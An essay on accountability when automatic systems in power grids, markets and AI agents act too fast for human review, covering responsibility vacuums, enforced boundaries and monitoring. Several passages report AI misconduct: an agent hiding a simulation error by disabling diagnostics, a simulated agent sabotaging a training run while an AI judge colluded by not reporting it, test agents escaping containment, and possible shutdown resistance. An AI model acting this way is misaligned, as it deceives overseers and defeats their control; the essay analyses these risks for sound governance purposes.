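# Accountability for Automatic Decisions Made Too Fast for Human Supervision

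## Fast automatic decisions in infrastructure and the people who answer for them

Power grids, stock exchanges, nuclear reactors, vehicles and computer networks all depend on automatic systems that act faster than a person can follow, or so often that no staff could review every action. This makes accountability difficult, because people usually decide who answers for a decision by looking for the person who made it, or who at least saw it before it took effect. In many of these fields, engineers and regulators no longer expect to find such a person. Instead, they set limits in advance and build equipment that keeps the system within them. Critics reply that somebody still has to choose the limits, so this only shifts the question of who answers for harm to that choice.

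An ordinary fault on a power line illustrates most of the difficulty. At about seven in the evening on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor, a device that protects equipment from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States. Protective equipment detected the fault and cut it off within 42 milliseconds. Controls then switched the line back on, as they normally do in case a fault has cleared by itself, but this one had not, and the equipment cut it off again. In its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025), the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, counted six such faults in 82 seconds. Together, the six voltage dips lasted about a third of a second.

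All of that went as the line's engineers intended. But some nearby data centers had controls that count voltage dips and typically switch the whole building to backup power after three dips in a minute. The building then stays on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. At the third dip, sixteen seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts. The grid's operators had not anticipated it and had to bring the voltage back down, though NERC judged that neither voltage nor frequency reached a dangerous level.

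No one at the utility decided to take 1,500 megawatts of load off the grid, and its equipment disconnected none of it. Someone had earlier configured the line to try reclosing three times, someone else had configured the data centers' controls to count to three, and the makers of the backup power units had built in additional behavior. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the reclosing sequence and the counting rule. Each choice looks defensible alone, and it is not obvious that anyone had considered them together.

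### Micro-decisions

Each of those switching actions is a micro-decision, one of the many small choices an automatic system makes that are too brief or too numerous for a person to review one by one. The term comes from *The Politics of Micro-Decisions* (2015), media theorist Florian Sprenger's book about how data crosses the internet. An email or a stock order passes through many nodes, and at each one Sprenger finds small choices about the data's path, how fast the node processes it and which packets go first.

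People play no part at the moment of routing, so "decision" is an odd word for it. Sprenger (2016) keeps the word deliberately in *The politics of micro-decisions*, an edited interview. He argues that describing routing as the mere execution of orders people gave beforehand obscures how political it is, since these choices settle who can reach whom and who has access to what. He sees the dispute over net neutrality as a dispute about micro-decisions.

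The description Sprenger rejects has some merit, though. He says himself that people write the protocols and that institutions negotiate over them at length, and those are the people to look for when establishing accountability. A relay (the device that detects a fault and signals a circuit breaker to open) cannot explain its action, but the engineer who chose its setting, the numerical value at which it acts, can explain that choice. "Micro-decision" is a good name for the event as long as it does not suggest that the relay deliberated or that nobody deliberated beforehand.

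### How fast, and how many

A system acts at machine speed when harm can happen before a person could notice, judge and step in. The term is relative, so the machine's time means little unless it is compared with the time a person would need.

For exchanges, *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) times races between trading firms on the London market, using records that include failed attempts. For relays, T&D World's *PNM Line Fault Cleared in 25 Milliseconds with SEL Tech* describes one fault on a line in New Mexico and separates the relay's time from the breaker's. It is a manufacturer's showcase, so most relays are probably slower. For human response times, PJM, which runs the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, reported how long its operators took to rebalance the system after a larger repeat of the 2024 event occurred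 on 22 July 2026. Stanford Law School's essay *AI and the Accountability Lag* gives a figure for hurried human review, taken from a report about doctors at the health insurer Cigna.

| Process | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Race between trading firms, most common length | 5 to 10 millionths of a second | Aquilina and colleagues |
| Fast relay detects a fault and signals the breaker | 1.56 thousandths of a second | T&D World |
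| Same fault, until the breaker has cleared it | about 24 thousandths of a second | T&D World |
| Each fault of 10 July 2024 | 42 to 66 thousandths of a second | NERC |
| Person reacts to an expected signal | about 0.2 seconds | common textbook value |
| Driver brakes for an unexpected hazard | roughly 1 to 1.5 seconds | common textbook value |
| Insurer's doctor denies a claim, average | 1.2 seconds, reportedly | Stanford Law School |
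| Operators rebalance the grid, 22 July 2026 | 9 minutes | PJM |
| Published review of the 2024 event | about 6 months | NERC |

Vehicles are near the middle of this range. Automatic brakes can start before a driver's foot has moved, but many hazards on the road develop slowly enough for an attentive person to help. Software agents, programs in which an AI model issues commands to other computer systems, have no typical speed. One step may take several seconds, long enough for somebody to read it, but an operator running hundreds of agents at once cannot read every step.

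That problem differs from the relay's, and the technology ethicist Daniel Susser offers a way to distinguish them in *Decision Time* (2022). He divides algorithmic speed into duration (how long a judgment takes), timing (whether it comes before or after the conduct being judged), frequency (how often judgments occur) and lived time (how the people affected experience all this). He writes mainly about judgments of people, such as credit scores and the removal of online posts, but duration and frequency also apply to machinery with little change.

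People can't supervise automatic decisions that happen too fast for them to intervene, or that are too numerous for them to review. The London data contain both problems. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* describes the trading study's sample as 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days, or about 51 million a day. A person who spent 1.2 seconds on each message, as in the Cigna denials, would need almost two years without sleep to review one day's messages. Adding staff or checking only a sample would help with the volume, but not with a race that is over in ten millionths of a second.

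An automatic system can also decide before the facts it needs are available. Susser imagines a post that reads like a death threat until later messages reveal that the sender's friend had lured him to a surprise party. A filter that judges the post in the first second will get it wrong, however good its model of language is, because the evidence does not exist yet. Similarly, after three dips in 2024, the data centers' controls could not tell a line that kept failing from the start of a long outage.

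A relay that clears a fault in 24 milliseconds is safer than one that takes a second, so speed alone is not the danger. Anders Sandberg, who works on the risks of emerging technology, argues in *There Is Plenty of Time at the Bottom* that loss of control comes from mismatches between a fast process and the slower one that is supposed to track or correct it. The 2026 event in Virginia fits this argument well. By PJM's account, a first group of data centers, drawing 2,970 megawatts, began to disconnect after a line fault. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 megawatts, to disconnect too. One set of automatic controls was reacting to another, and people intervened afterwards. The operators still restored the balance in nine minutes, within the thirty-minute standard, and the grid suffered no significant reliability problem. A gap in speed does harm when the slower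 side has too little slack to absorb what happens before it can respond, and that morning it had enough.

### Accountability and its neighbors

In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman (2021) describes accountability as a relation in which one agent accounts to another for some state of affairs, by some standard. For infrastructure, it helps to add that the first agent must explain its conduct and that the second can judge it and impose consequences. A claim that someone is accountable should therefore specify who answers, to whom, for what, by what standard, and with what consequence.

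The question people most often skip about accountability is who it is owed to. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which political scientists have found highly accountable to the governments that authorize it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. The data centers look much the same. Their controls protected the servers, as their owners wanted, but the people who run the grid had no comparable claim on them. PJM noted that, as of August 2026, NERC's reliability standards did not apply to computational loads, the category that covers data centers and cryptocurrency mines. The chair of PJM's operating committee complained that the data centers were disconnecting too early. He may well have been right, but he had no NERC standard to hold them to.

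Regulators have since begun to set standards for large computational loads. Six days before the 2026 event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of the year. PJM did not expect the rules on ride-through, or staying connected through a voltage dip, until 2027, about three years after the first large loss of load. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each sent the commission proposals in November. PJM's filings include ride-through provisions meant to prevent a repeat of the July event, according to *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

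People often use the word "accountability" for three other ideas. Causal responsibility means having caused an event, and an object can have it, as the failed arrestor does. Moral responsibility is about whether blame or praise would be fair, which depends on what a person intended, knew or should have known. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty, and it can exist without fault or understanding. A law could make a data center's owner pay for every megawatt of load that disconnects from the grid without warning, even if the owner wasn't careless. An owner who paid each time but never had to explain why the controls count to three would be liable without being accountable in the full sense.

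Philosophers disagree about whether accountability requires moral responsibility. On one view that Lechterman describes, people can be accountable only for what they are responsible for. If so, nobody has to answer for a harm for which nobody deserves blame, which is the worry behind talk of "responsibility gaps". Lechterman also discusses Helen Nissenbaum, who writes about computing and holds that people can be accountable for what their subordinates, pets or machines do without being responsible for it. Her usage suits infrastructure better, because we expect a grid company to explain a blackout before anyone knows whether somebody behaved badly, and the explanation is often how we find out.

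Lechterman also cites Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders, who would call an artificial agent itself accountable because people can modify or delete it. Under the definition used here, modifying or deleting an agent is repair rather than accountability. Replacing a faulty relay may prevent the next accident, but it doesn't establish who chose the relay or who should have tested it.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

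Supervision means that a person or institution checks individual decisions before or while they take effect and can stop them. It has two common forms. In the first, a person must approve each act. In the second, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can veto. Lechterman uses the familiar labels human "in the loop" for the first and human "on the loop" for the second, and adds "out of the loop" for systems that nobody actively watches.

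The two forms fail under different conditions. Approval fails early as the number of acts grows, because every act waits for a person. A watcher with a veto can handle more acts, since most can pass without comment, but the veto works only if the act lasts long enough to interrupt, and 42 milliseconds is too short.

A supervisor also needs more than a formal right to say no. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), a paper on organizations that run many software agents, distinguishes authority over a decision from capacity, which a person has only if they can work out, in the time available, what went into the decision and how it might go wrong. Past some rate of decisions, a reviewer may keep the authority but lose the capacity. Approval then becomes what the paper calls ritual review, because it no longer depends on understanding the decision. If the reported figure for Cigna is right, it is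 hard to see a denial made in 1.2 seconds as anything else. Expertise does not help much at that speed, since the Cigna reviewers were physicians.

Review after the event cannot stop an automatic action, so it does not count as supervision, but it can still help hold people accountable. NERC's investigators had months to reconstruct a third of a second of low voltage, and they found an interaction that no one watching a screen that evening could have worked out in time. But according to Stanford Law School's essay, another automatic action may cost almost nothing, while each disputed case still needs individual attention. Susser calls a related effect displacement: social media companies sped up the removal of posts, made many errors, and then had to build slow appeals processes to deal with them. Review also comes too late for harm that cannot be undone.

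### Enforced boundaries

If people cannot check individual decisions in time, they can still decide in advance which ones a system will be unable to carry out. An enforced boundary is a limit fixed in advance and applied by a mechanism that the deciding system cannot change or ignore. The limit has to be fixed in advance because setting it during an emergency would be another fast decision, and a system that can edit its own limit is not reliably bound by it.

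Everyday devices, several of them from Susser's discussion of prevention and punishment, illustrate the differences between instructions, warnings, monitors and enforced boundaries. A sign that forbids entry is an instruction, and it works only if the reader complies. A dashboard chime is a warning, which the driver may ignore. An ankle tag that alerts the authorities when its wearer leaves home is a monitor, which reports a breach but does not prevent it. A locked door is an enforced boundary, and so is a breathalyzer wired to a car's ignition if the driver cannot bypass it. Engineers similarly distinguish a hard limit, which blocks an action, from a soft limit, which gives a warning that someone can override.

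The same distinctions apply to software. Telling an AI agent never to delete a database is an instruction, even if the agent has obeyed it every time so far. Withholding permission to delete the database is a boundary, as long as the agent cannot grant itself that permission.

Boundaries have a drawback that instructions do not. Susser draws on the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who warned that near-perfect enforcement of a badly written rule amplifies the rule's errors and locks them in. A lock can't make an exception for a good reason, as a guard can, and neither could the data centers' counting rule, which did exactly what its owners had set it to do while the grid lost 1,500 megawatts. Whoever decides where a boundary lies, the boundary-setter, therefore makes a choice that will repeat at machine speed, in circumstances they may not have foreseen and with effects on people they may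 never have consulted.

Whoever set the boundary had time to think, unlike the relay, and can be asked for reasons. Whether anyone does ask depends on law and institutions, and practice differs considerably between an exchange, a reactor and a car. When an enforced boundary replaces supervision, must an identifiable person or body still explain why it was set there, to someone who can judge the explanation and impose consequences for a bad one?

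## The argument for enforced boundaries in place of supervision

The case for relying on enforced boundaries, and giving up the supervision of single decisions, depends on six claims:

1. Automatic systems make decisions faster than people can review them.
2. Slowing these systems to the pace of review would cost too much.
3. A person who approves a decision without understanding it is not accountable for it.
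4. People can state the harms that matter in advance, as limits.
5. A mechanism can enforce those limits at the system's own speed.
6. Someone answers for the limits.

If all six are true, institutions should supervise boundaries rather than individual decisions. Setting a boundary is also a decision, but it happens rarely enough that someone can examine and refuse it before it takes effect.

One of these claims can be true while the other is false. A system could be far too fast to supervise, and the harms it might do could be too varied to write down as limits. The sensible response would then be to slow the system down or not run it, because reviewers still couldn't keep up.

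### Whether decisions outrun review

Oleg Romanchuk and Roman Bondar make this claim in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, which is about companies where AI agents write software and a person must approve each change before it goes live. They call the rate at which the agents produce decisions needing approval G, and the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them H. As long as G is no greater than H, the reviewer can examine every change. Once G passes some multiple of H, which they write as τ (tau), the reviewer has less time for each decision than anyone would need to work out what the change does, and approval becomes ritual review.

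If a review takes ten minutes, one person can check 48 decisions in an eight-hour day. A system that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day, so it would need 1,800 reviewers, with 600 at work at any moment. Cutting the review to one minute would reduce the total to 180, though a minute may not be long enough to understand much. At ten minutes each, the London stock market's 51 million messages a day would need more than a million reviewers. A company can add agents by paying for more computing, but its capacity for human review grows at best in proportion to the number of people it employs.

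Romanchuk and Bondar measure none of this. They make the structural argument that for any fixed H, some G is large enough to overwhelm it, so they see no need to estimate τ. This argument shows that a limit exists, but not that any particular company has reached it. They also assert, without evidence, that review collapses suddenly at the threshold instead of getting steadily worse.

Some evidence comes from GitHub, where programmers share code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks how often someone other than the author formally reviews a proposed change in open-source AI projects. The rate stayed at about 80% for changes with no trace of AI use and was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such traces. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from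 about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

That fits the model, but the gap between AI and non-AI changes disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of the gap. The rate also measures only whether a review happened, not how careful it was.

### Sampling and machine reviewers

A company can review a random sample of decisions instead of all of them. In the example above, checking one decision in a hundred would take 18 reviewers instead of 1,800. If one decision in a thousand is faulty, the system makes about 86 faulty decisions a day, and the sample has roughly a 58% chance of including at least one of them on the first day. Reviewers would probably find a recurring fault within a few days. But a single disastrous decision has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, and even if it is included, the review comes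 too late unless the system holds sampled decisions until someone has checked them.

Sampling is a good way to check whether a boundary is in the right place, but a poor way to stop a particular act. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on using AI models to write, defend and attack software, predicts that at high volume, auditing a sample of bounded actions will catch more errors than asking a person to approve each one, because the approver stops paying attention. Ghanem hasn't tested this hypothesis, but says it would be refuted if approvers kept catching errors at the same rate as the volume rose.

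The other option is automated review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Anthropic says most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but it suspects that approval has become a habit. In auto mode, software reviews the commands instead, and Anthropic says this matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. However, the company was testing its own product, and the human reviewers in the comparison may have barely been reading the requests.

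A machine reviewer can keep up with the volume, but it may make the same mistakes as the system it reviews. Ghanem borrows a formula for this from older work on software reliability. Let b be the chance that the system makes an error in a given situation, and t the chance that the reviewer misses it. The share of decisions in which an error gets past both is:

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

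The covariance measures how much the two tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose each fails 10% of the time overall. If their failures are unrelated, an error slips through in 1% of decisions. Now suppose a tenth of situations are hard for both, and each fails in 55% of those and 5% of the rest. Each still fails 10% of the time overall, but an error now slips through in 3.25% of decisions, more than three times as many.

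The evidence Ghanem cites on the size of this effect for AI models is mixed. In one preprint, which tested programs written by coding agents, taking a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another preprint, combining five programs achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because the companies train on much of the same public material.

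AI review has not clearly relieved the people who use it, either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, looked for a link between using AI for review and having less trouble with the volume of changes. Its results do not support the idea that AI review removes the problem. The interviews suggest that people adopted AI review because they already had too much to read, so the correlation can't show whether it helped.

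Even a very good machine reviewer would not restore supervision by a person or institution. Someone has to choose the reviewer, decide how strict it should be and answer for what it lets through, which is close to the role of someone who sets boundaries.

### Whether slowing down costs too much

In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves* (Communications of the ACM), Rahul Chandel, an engineer who has worked on financial and messaging platforms, complains about slow review. His team ran a platform that delivered two million messages a second, including regulatory notices, across 47 markets. Every new algorithm led to weeks of legal and compliance review, and European requirements stopped the whole operation for several weeks.

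Chandel's lawyers were reviewing the rules the system would follow, which is roughly what the argument for boundaries recommends. Nobody was supervising single decisions by reading two million messages a second. The cost is real, and it shows that supervising boundaries can be slow and expensive too.

Computer security is a stronger example. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites a security firm's report of an AI-assisted intruder moving between systems within 27 seconds. A defender who waits for somebody to read an alert, judge it and cut off access will usually be too late. Likewise, a utility that slowed its relays to give a person time to think would leave faults on the line longer and make the grid more dangerous.

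Still, nobody has to run a system faster than they can check it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of every action of a long-running agent as "impossible by construction", but approval is possible if the agent waits, although waiting makes it much less useful. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Who Can Say No?* about companies that use AI to build AI. They call letting checking fall behind building "a choice", which companies make because checking takes time and they are racing. They also argue that letting a system act faster than humans can respond is a decision to give away control. They group it with decisions that nobody can undo, and say it shouldn't happen unless two people authorize it beforehand.

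*The Responsibility Vacuum* allows for this objection, because one of the model's conditions is that the organization values throughput over depth of review. The people who manage the organization set that priority and could change it.

The objection seems right, but how much it matters depends on who would be harmed by slowing down. Slowing a relay would put everyone near the line at risk. A trading firm that slowed down would lose races to its rivals, but it is less clear what anyone else would lose if all the firms slowed down together. A competitor can have strong reasons not to slow down alone even when everyone would be better off if all the competitors did. Rosenbacke and colleagues see AI companies in that position. As a first step, they ask each company to record its decisions, name who holds each power, and publish how long a new system took to build and how long an independent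 team took to check it. The company would also state in advance which checks it must finish before it takes the next major step.

Somebody decided how fast the system would run, and that person can explain the decision. A speed limit is a boundary, so anyone who sets the system's boundaries without considering one has left out an important choice.

### Approval without understanding

Romanchuk and Bondar build their definition of a responsibility vacuum on the difference between authority over a decision and the capacity to understand it. For a decision D, and for every person or body E, they write:

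ResponsibilityVacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

In words, a vacuum exists exactly when the decision has taken effect and no E had both authority over it and capacity for it. Someone can have one without the other. A senior reviewer with four hundred changes waiting has the authority but not the capacity, while an engineer with a free afternoon may have the capacity but work in another department and have no authority over the decision.

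The model derives the vacuum from five conditions:

- G can exceed any fixed H.
- Approval requires a formal human act, such as a signature.
- Nobody owns a batch of decisions as a whole.
- The organization favors throughput over depth of review.
- The organization assigns authority decision by decision.

The conditions about batches and assigning authority overlap a good deal, because an organization that gave someone ownership of a whole batch would no longer be assigning authority only decision by decision. The model covers only decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong, such as deploying software or making a payment.

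When something goes wrong, companies often add automated checks. Software teams already run tests on every change, which can show whether the program still builds and passes the existing tests, but not whether those tests are sufficient or the change does what anyone wanted. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding more checks makes the vacuum worse. A reviewer with limited time will look at whatever is quickest to read, and a row of green ticks is much quicker to read than code. As checks are added, the reviewer reads less code, and eventually the team stops expecting anyone to read it. H itself then falls, even though the company employs as many reviewers as before.

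The argument assumes that the company will use any time saved by automated checks to approve more changes, but reviewers might instead use it to concentrate on the hard parts. Even if the assumption holds, more checks can still make the software better, though the approver understands less of it. After a failure, investigators have trouble finding anyone who understood the software. The reviewer points to the tests that passed, some of which may have relied on an agent's own report that its work was complete.

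Better-designed review can delay this. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning accountability in systems built on language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning. For substantive review, reviewers need to see the evidence, how uncertain the system is and the criteria for a good answer. They also need an employer who will accept the consequences when they say no, which software cannot provide. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), reviewers who face too many decisions come to trust the output, tire of repeated requests and may eventually lose the skills they would need to object. All this can happen well before anything visibly fails.

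Accountability requires people to understand whatever they are answering for, though not every decision involved. A critic could object that people answer for things they don't understand all the time. A chief executive signs accounts that other people prepared, and a minister may resign over a mistake by an official the minister never met. But nobody supposes that the chief executive checked each entry, only that he or she is answerable for the arrangement that produced the accounts, such as who prepared them and what controls were in place, and had time to learn about it. This favors making people answer for something they have time to understand.

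Romanchuk and Bondar describe three ways to respond to the vacuum. A company can limit the number of decisions to what people can verify, which gives up much of the benefit of automation. It can make someone responsible for a batch of decisions or for the whole system, and accept that this person will answer for some results nobody examined. Or it can openly give the system authority to act and accept liability for the results. They concede that this last option leaves the vacuum in place for individual decisions and merely makes it official. Making someone responsible for the whole system is closest to the argument for boundaries, but it doesn't by itself limit what the system can do.

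### Consequences that never reach the component that acts

When a person runs a system, the prospect of answering for a mistake can influence their decisions. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that this influence is missing when an AI agent does the job. A scientist who hides a flaw in a computer simulation knows they may lose their job or reputation. Engineers can retrain an agent, restrict its tools or switch it off, but it has no career to protect, so none of this deters it. The consequences fall on the people and organizations around it. He calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

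DeBardeleben separates alignment, accountability and liability, which people often treat as solutions to the same problem. Alignment means training a model to behave as people intend. Accountability makes a person's future depend on their present decisions. Liability gives the company that sells or deploys the system a reason to prevent harm and to repair it. A well-behaved agent still has nothing at stake, and a company that expects to pay for damage has a motive to restrain its agent but still has to build something that does so.

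An obvious objection is that nobody holds an autopilot accountable either. We hold the manufacturer and the airline responsible, and we could treat AI agents the same way. DeBardeleben accepts much of this and says his own argument depends on it. But he argues that the company's liability has to lead to controls that are in place before the agent acts, because otherwise it only determines who pays afterwards.

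The reply does show that the asymmetry is older than AI, since relays have nothing to lose either. The asymmetry matters more when an agent replaces an operator who had something to lose, because the organization may not notice that it has removed a safeguard along with the person. Giving the agent something to lose is not an attractive fix. DeBardeleben warns that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or conceal its defects.

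### Stating harms in advance

If deterrence doesn't work on the component that acts, its designers have to restrict what it can do, and someone must decide what to allow. Ghanem proposes an action envelope, a class of actions that an accountable person authorizes a system to take within stated bounds without further approval. He intends it for security decisions that can't wait, such as isolating a computer that is leaking data. The system takes actions inside the envelope at machine speed, and people audit them afterwards. It can't take any other action without approval, even an urgent one.

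The main test for including an action in the envelope is whether the organization could reverse a mistake soon enough to tolerate it. A system might block a suspicious network address by itself if the block expires after an hour, because someone blocked by mistake then loses access only for that hour. It might isolate a working server only if engineers have tested that they can restore it. Ghanem also considers how severe the harm would be, how long a competent review takes, whether there is an independent way to verify the action, and whether an attacker could manipulate the information used to choose it. People must always decide on changes to the envelope itself.

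Ghanem's rules are not entirely consistent about reversibility. He calls it the defining property of an action inside the envelope, but his table of conditions also allows an urgent action that is hard to reverse, as long as an independent check can verify it. The looser version is probably more useful for infrastructure, because a collision can't be undone and a completed trade often can't be either. Ghanem himself says that physical systems would need separate treatment.

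The responsibility vacuum concerns decisions that people cannot easily reverse, but the strict form of the envelope allows only decisions that they can. It therefore excludes a car's decision to brake or swerve within a fraction of a second, which is also too fast for human approval. The car's designers need limits that keep irreversible actions acceptably safe, and these are much harder to specify than a rule that allows only reversible actions.

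Actions that are each within their limit can still add up to a large total. Suppose an agent may spend up to 100 dollars at a time without asking. If it spends 100 dollars every second for 45 minutes, it makes 2,700 payments and spends 270,000 dollars without breaking the rule. A cumulative cap of 5,000 dollars an hour would stop it after 50 seconds. Whoever sets the cap must also decide what period it covers and which agents share it, because a hundred agents with separate caps could still spend 500,000 dollars in an hour.

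A cumulative cap can be a soft limit. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes software that coordinates agents and pauses them for human review when costs accumulate or their behavior looks unusual. In the spending example, that could call for human review once instead of 2,700 times.

Non-financial harms are harder to add up. DeBardeleben imagines an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the simulation to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or switching off a diagnostic, but this would hide a physical error. A rule could forbid switching off the diagnostic. It is harder to write a rule that distinguishes a reasonable change of tolerance from a misleading one, or that catches twenty individually reasonable changes that together make the result worthless. He recommends that an auditor check the whole sequence of actions for this kind of drift.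 Relays can also cause harm while operating within their limits, so the problem is not unique to AI.

Limits also work poorly against harms that a mechanism cannot recognize. An insurer could cap the number of claims its software denies each day, but the cap would not identify which denials were wrong. Defending his article in Communications of the ACM, Chandel says that he means routine compliance work such as fraud detection, and that decisions about criminal justice or medical coverage need human judgment. This is a large concession, because it limits the argument to harms that a mechanism can recognize and so excludes many of the automatic decisions that people most resent.

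Singapore's government has combined enforced boundaries with human supervision. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, accepts that continuous human oversight of agents becomes impractical at scale, and tells organizations to assess and limit the risks beforehand. A government summary, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, describes limits on the agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data. Organizations should also define significant checkpoints that require human approval. This version of the argument seems more plausible than one that gives up supervision entirely, as long as the checkpoints are few and the agent waits at each one.

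### Enforcing the limits at the system's own speed

Comparing a payment with a maximum is much simpler than deciding whether to make the payment, so a simple limit can usually keep up with the system it restricts. More complicated limits take longer. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi argue that enforcement must match the speed of the system, a principle they call temporal parity. They propose, but haven't built or tested, a gateway between a company's AI systems and its other resources. The gateway would intercept each request and permit it, modify it, refuse it or pass it to a person, taking less than a tenth of a second for ordinary requests.

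A tenth of a second is quick enough for a software agent that takes several seconds per step, but it is about four times as long as the New Mexico relay and breaker needed to clear a fault, and ten thousand times as long as a ten-microsecond race between trading firms. The proposed gateway also relies partly on machine learning to judge how risky a request is. Such a risk score is less predictable than a numerical maximum, and whoever set the boundary would find it harder to explain afterwards why the gateway allowed one request and refused another.

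A more basic worry is where the limits sit. In the original article, Chandel asks whether governance could be internal to AI systems, which would interpret and enforce changing policies "without human mediation". A reader objected in a comment beneath the article that governance requires a separation of powers, and compared the idea to letting companies write and enforce their own laws. Chandel replied in Communications of the ACM that he wants people to write the rules and the system to be incapable of violating them, with people able to stop it. That is close to an enforced boundary, but the article also described systems that adjust their own governance strategies, and the reader's objection still applies to those.

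*Governing AI that actually listens*, an opinion piece from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, goes further than Chandel. It looks forward to agents that carry their own rules, enforce them internally and become the source of accountability. However well such an agent behaved, its rules would still be instructions that it follows. If it misread one, nothing outside the agent would stop the action, and DeBardeleben's asymmetry means the agent would have nothing to lose.

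His alternative is engineered heterogeneity, which means that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. In the simulation example, one component drafts a change and a critic examines it together with the diagnostic evidence. A gate holds sensitive changes for further approval. The component that carries out the change can reach only a staging area, so it can't touch the rest of the system, and a separate auditor later reads the record. DeBardeleben adds a list of ordinary engineering controls:

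- The agent has only the tools its task requires.
- Engineers test proposed changes in a disposable environment before approving them.
- Sensitive actions need a second approval, from a person or an independent system.
- Nobody can alter the log of what the agent did and who authorized it.
- The system refuses to act when its authorization is unclear.
- People can reverse actions, and can stop the agent from outside it.
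- The organization keeps testing the controls as the system changes.

Only some of these controls are enforced boundaries. Restricting the tools prevents an action, whereas a log helps people explain an action later. A second approval is supervision, so it has the same problems of volume. Combining these controls is sensible because no single one covers everything.

However, formal separation may provide little protection. DeBardeleben describes a case simulated by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge that reviewed the record declined to report it because the judge shared the agent's objection. Separate components can also fail together if they depend on the same tool or the same misleading information. A barrier may also fail, as in July 2026, when agents being tested at OpenAI escaped the environment meant to contain them.

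### Who answers for the limits

Ghanem gives this job to an accountable owner, a named person who decides what the system is supposed to do, sets policy on which actions it may take alone, and answers for the results even when nobody approved the individual action. The owner should not belong to the team that builds or runs the models. Ghanem keeps a person in this role because a mechanism can only check actions against the limit it was given. If that limit permits something harmful, the mechanism will allow it every time, so somebody has to be entitled to say that the limit is wrong.

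Naming an owner does little good if the organization forgets why the system exists. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that an agent stores its instruction but not the purpose behind it, and may keep running after the person who set it up has moved on. They want every agent to have a named owner, a one-line statement of purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and a date on which it shuts down unless somebody extends its term. They cite a survey in which 82% of organizations had discovered unapproved agents at work, while only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old agents. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and they advise treating its figures as rough. If the figures are even roughly right, many organizations do not yet meet the last of the six conditions.

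They also insist that a record with a name on it is not enough unless a bad explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction. They would judge a decision by whether its owner disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, not by its outcome. If people were judged by outcomes, they would choose whichever limit was easiest to defend, which might not be the safest one.

Critics say that enforced boundaries only move accountability elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly agree, writing that rules do not remove discretion but "relocate it into defining, measuring, and verifying the trigger". Moving it still has a clear advantage, because an owner who reviews a few limits a month has time to understand them, so G is far below H. A company could lose this advantage by letting software rewrite the limits every few minutes, since the owner would then approve them as blindly as any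 reviewer approves code.

The harder problem is that each limit can have a competent owner while nobody is accountable for how the limits work together, as with the power line's reclosing sequence and the data centers' counting rule in July 2024.

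## Order limits on stock exchanges

US law makes brokers responsible for the limits on automatic stock trading. Orders reach an exchange through a broker, which must check each one automatically before sending it, keep control of the checks, and have its chief executive certify them every year. British rules for trading firms are broadly similar. Even so, Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 when a faulty program flooded the market with orders, and in 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business mistakenly tried to sell $444 billion of shares. Both firms had many limits, but neither had a hard limit on the combined size of its orders.

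### Where the check sits

When a fund wants to sell half a million shares, a program at its broker usually splits the instruction, called the parent order, into many small child orders. If the fund sent one large order, other traders would see it and the price would fall. A router then picks an exchange or other trading venue for each child order. No person approves the child orders, so each is a micro-decision. A pre-trade check runs just before a child order leaves for the venue, which is the broker's last chance to stop it.

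The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. The SEC's release explaining the rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), notes that programs could already place more than 1,000 orders a second. If a program malfunctioned and repeatedly ordered 300 shares at $20 each, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

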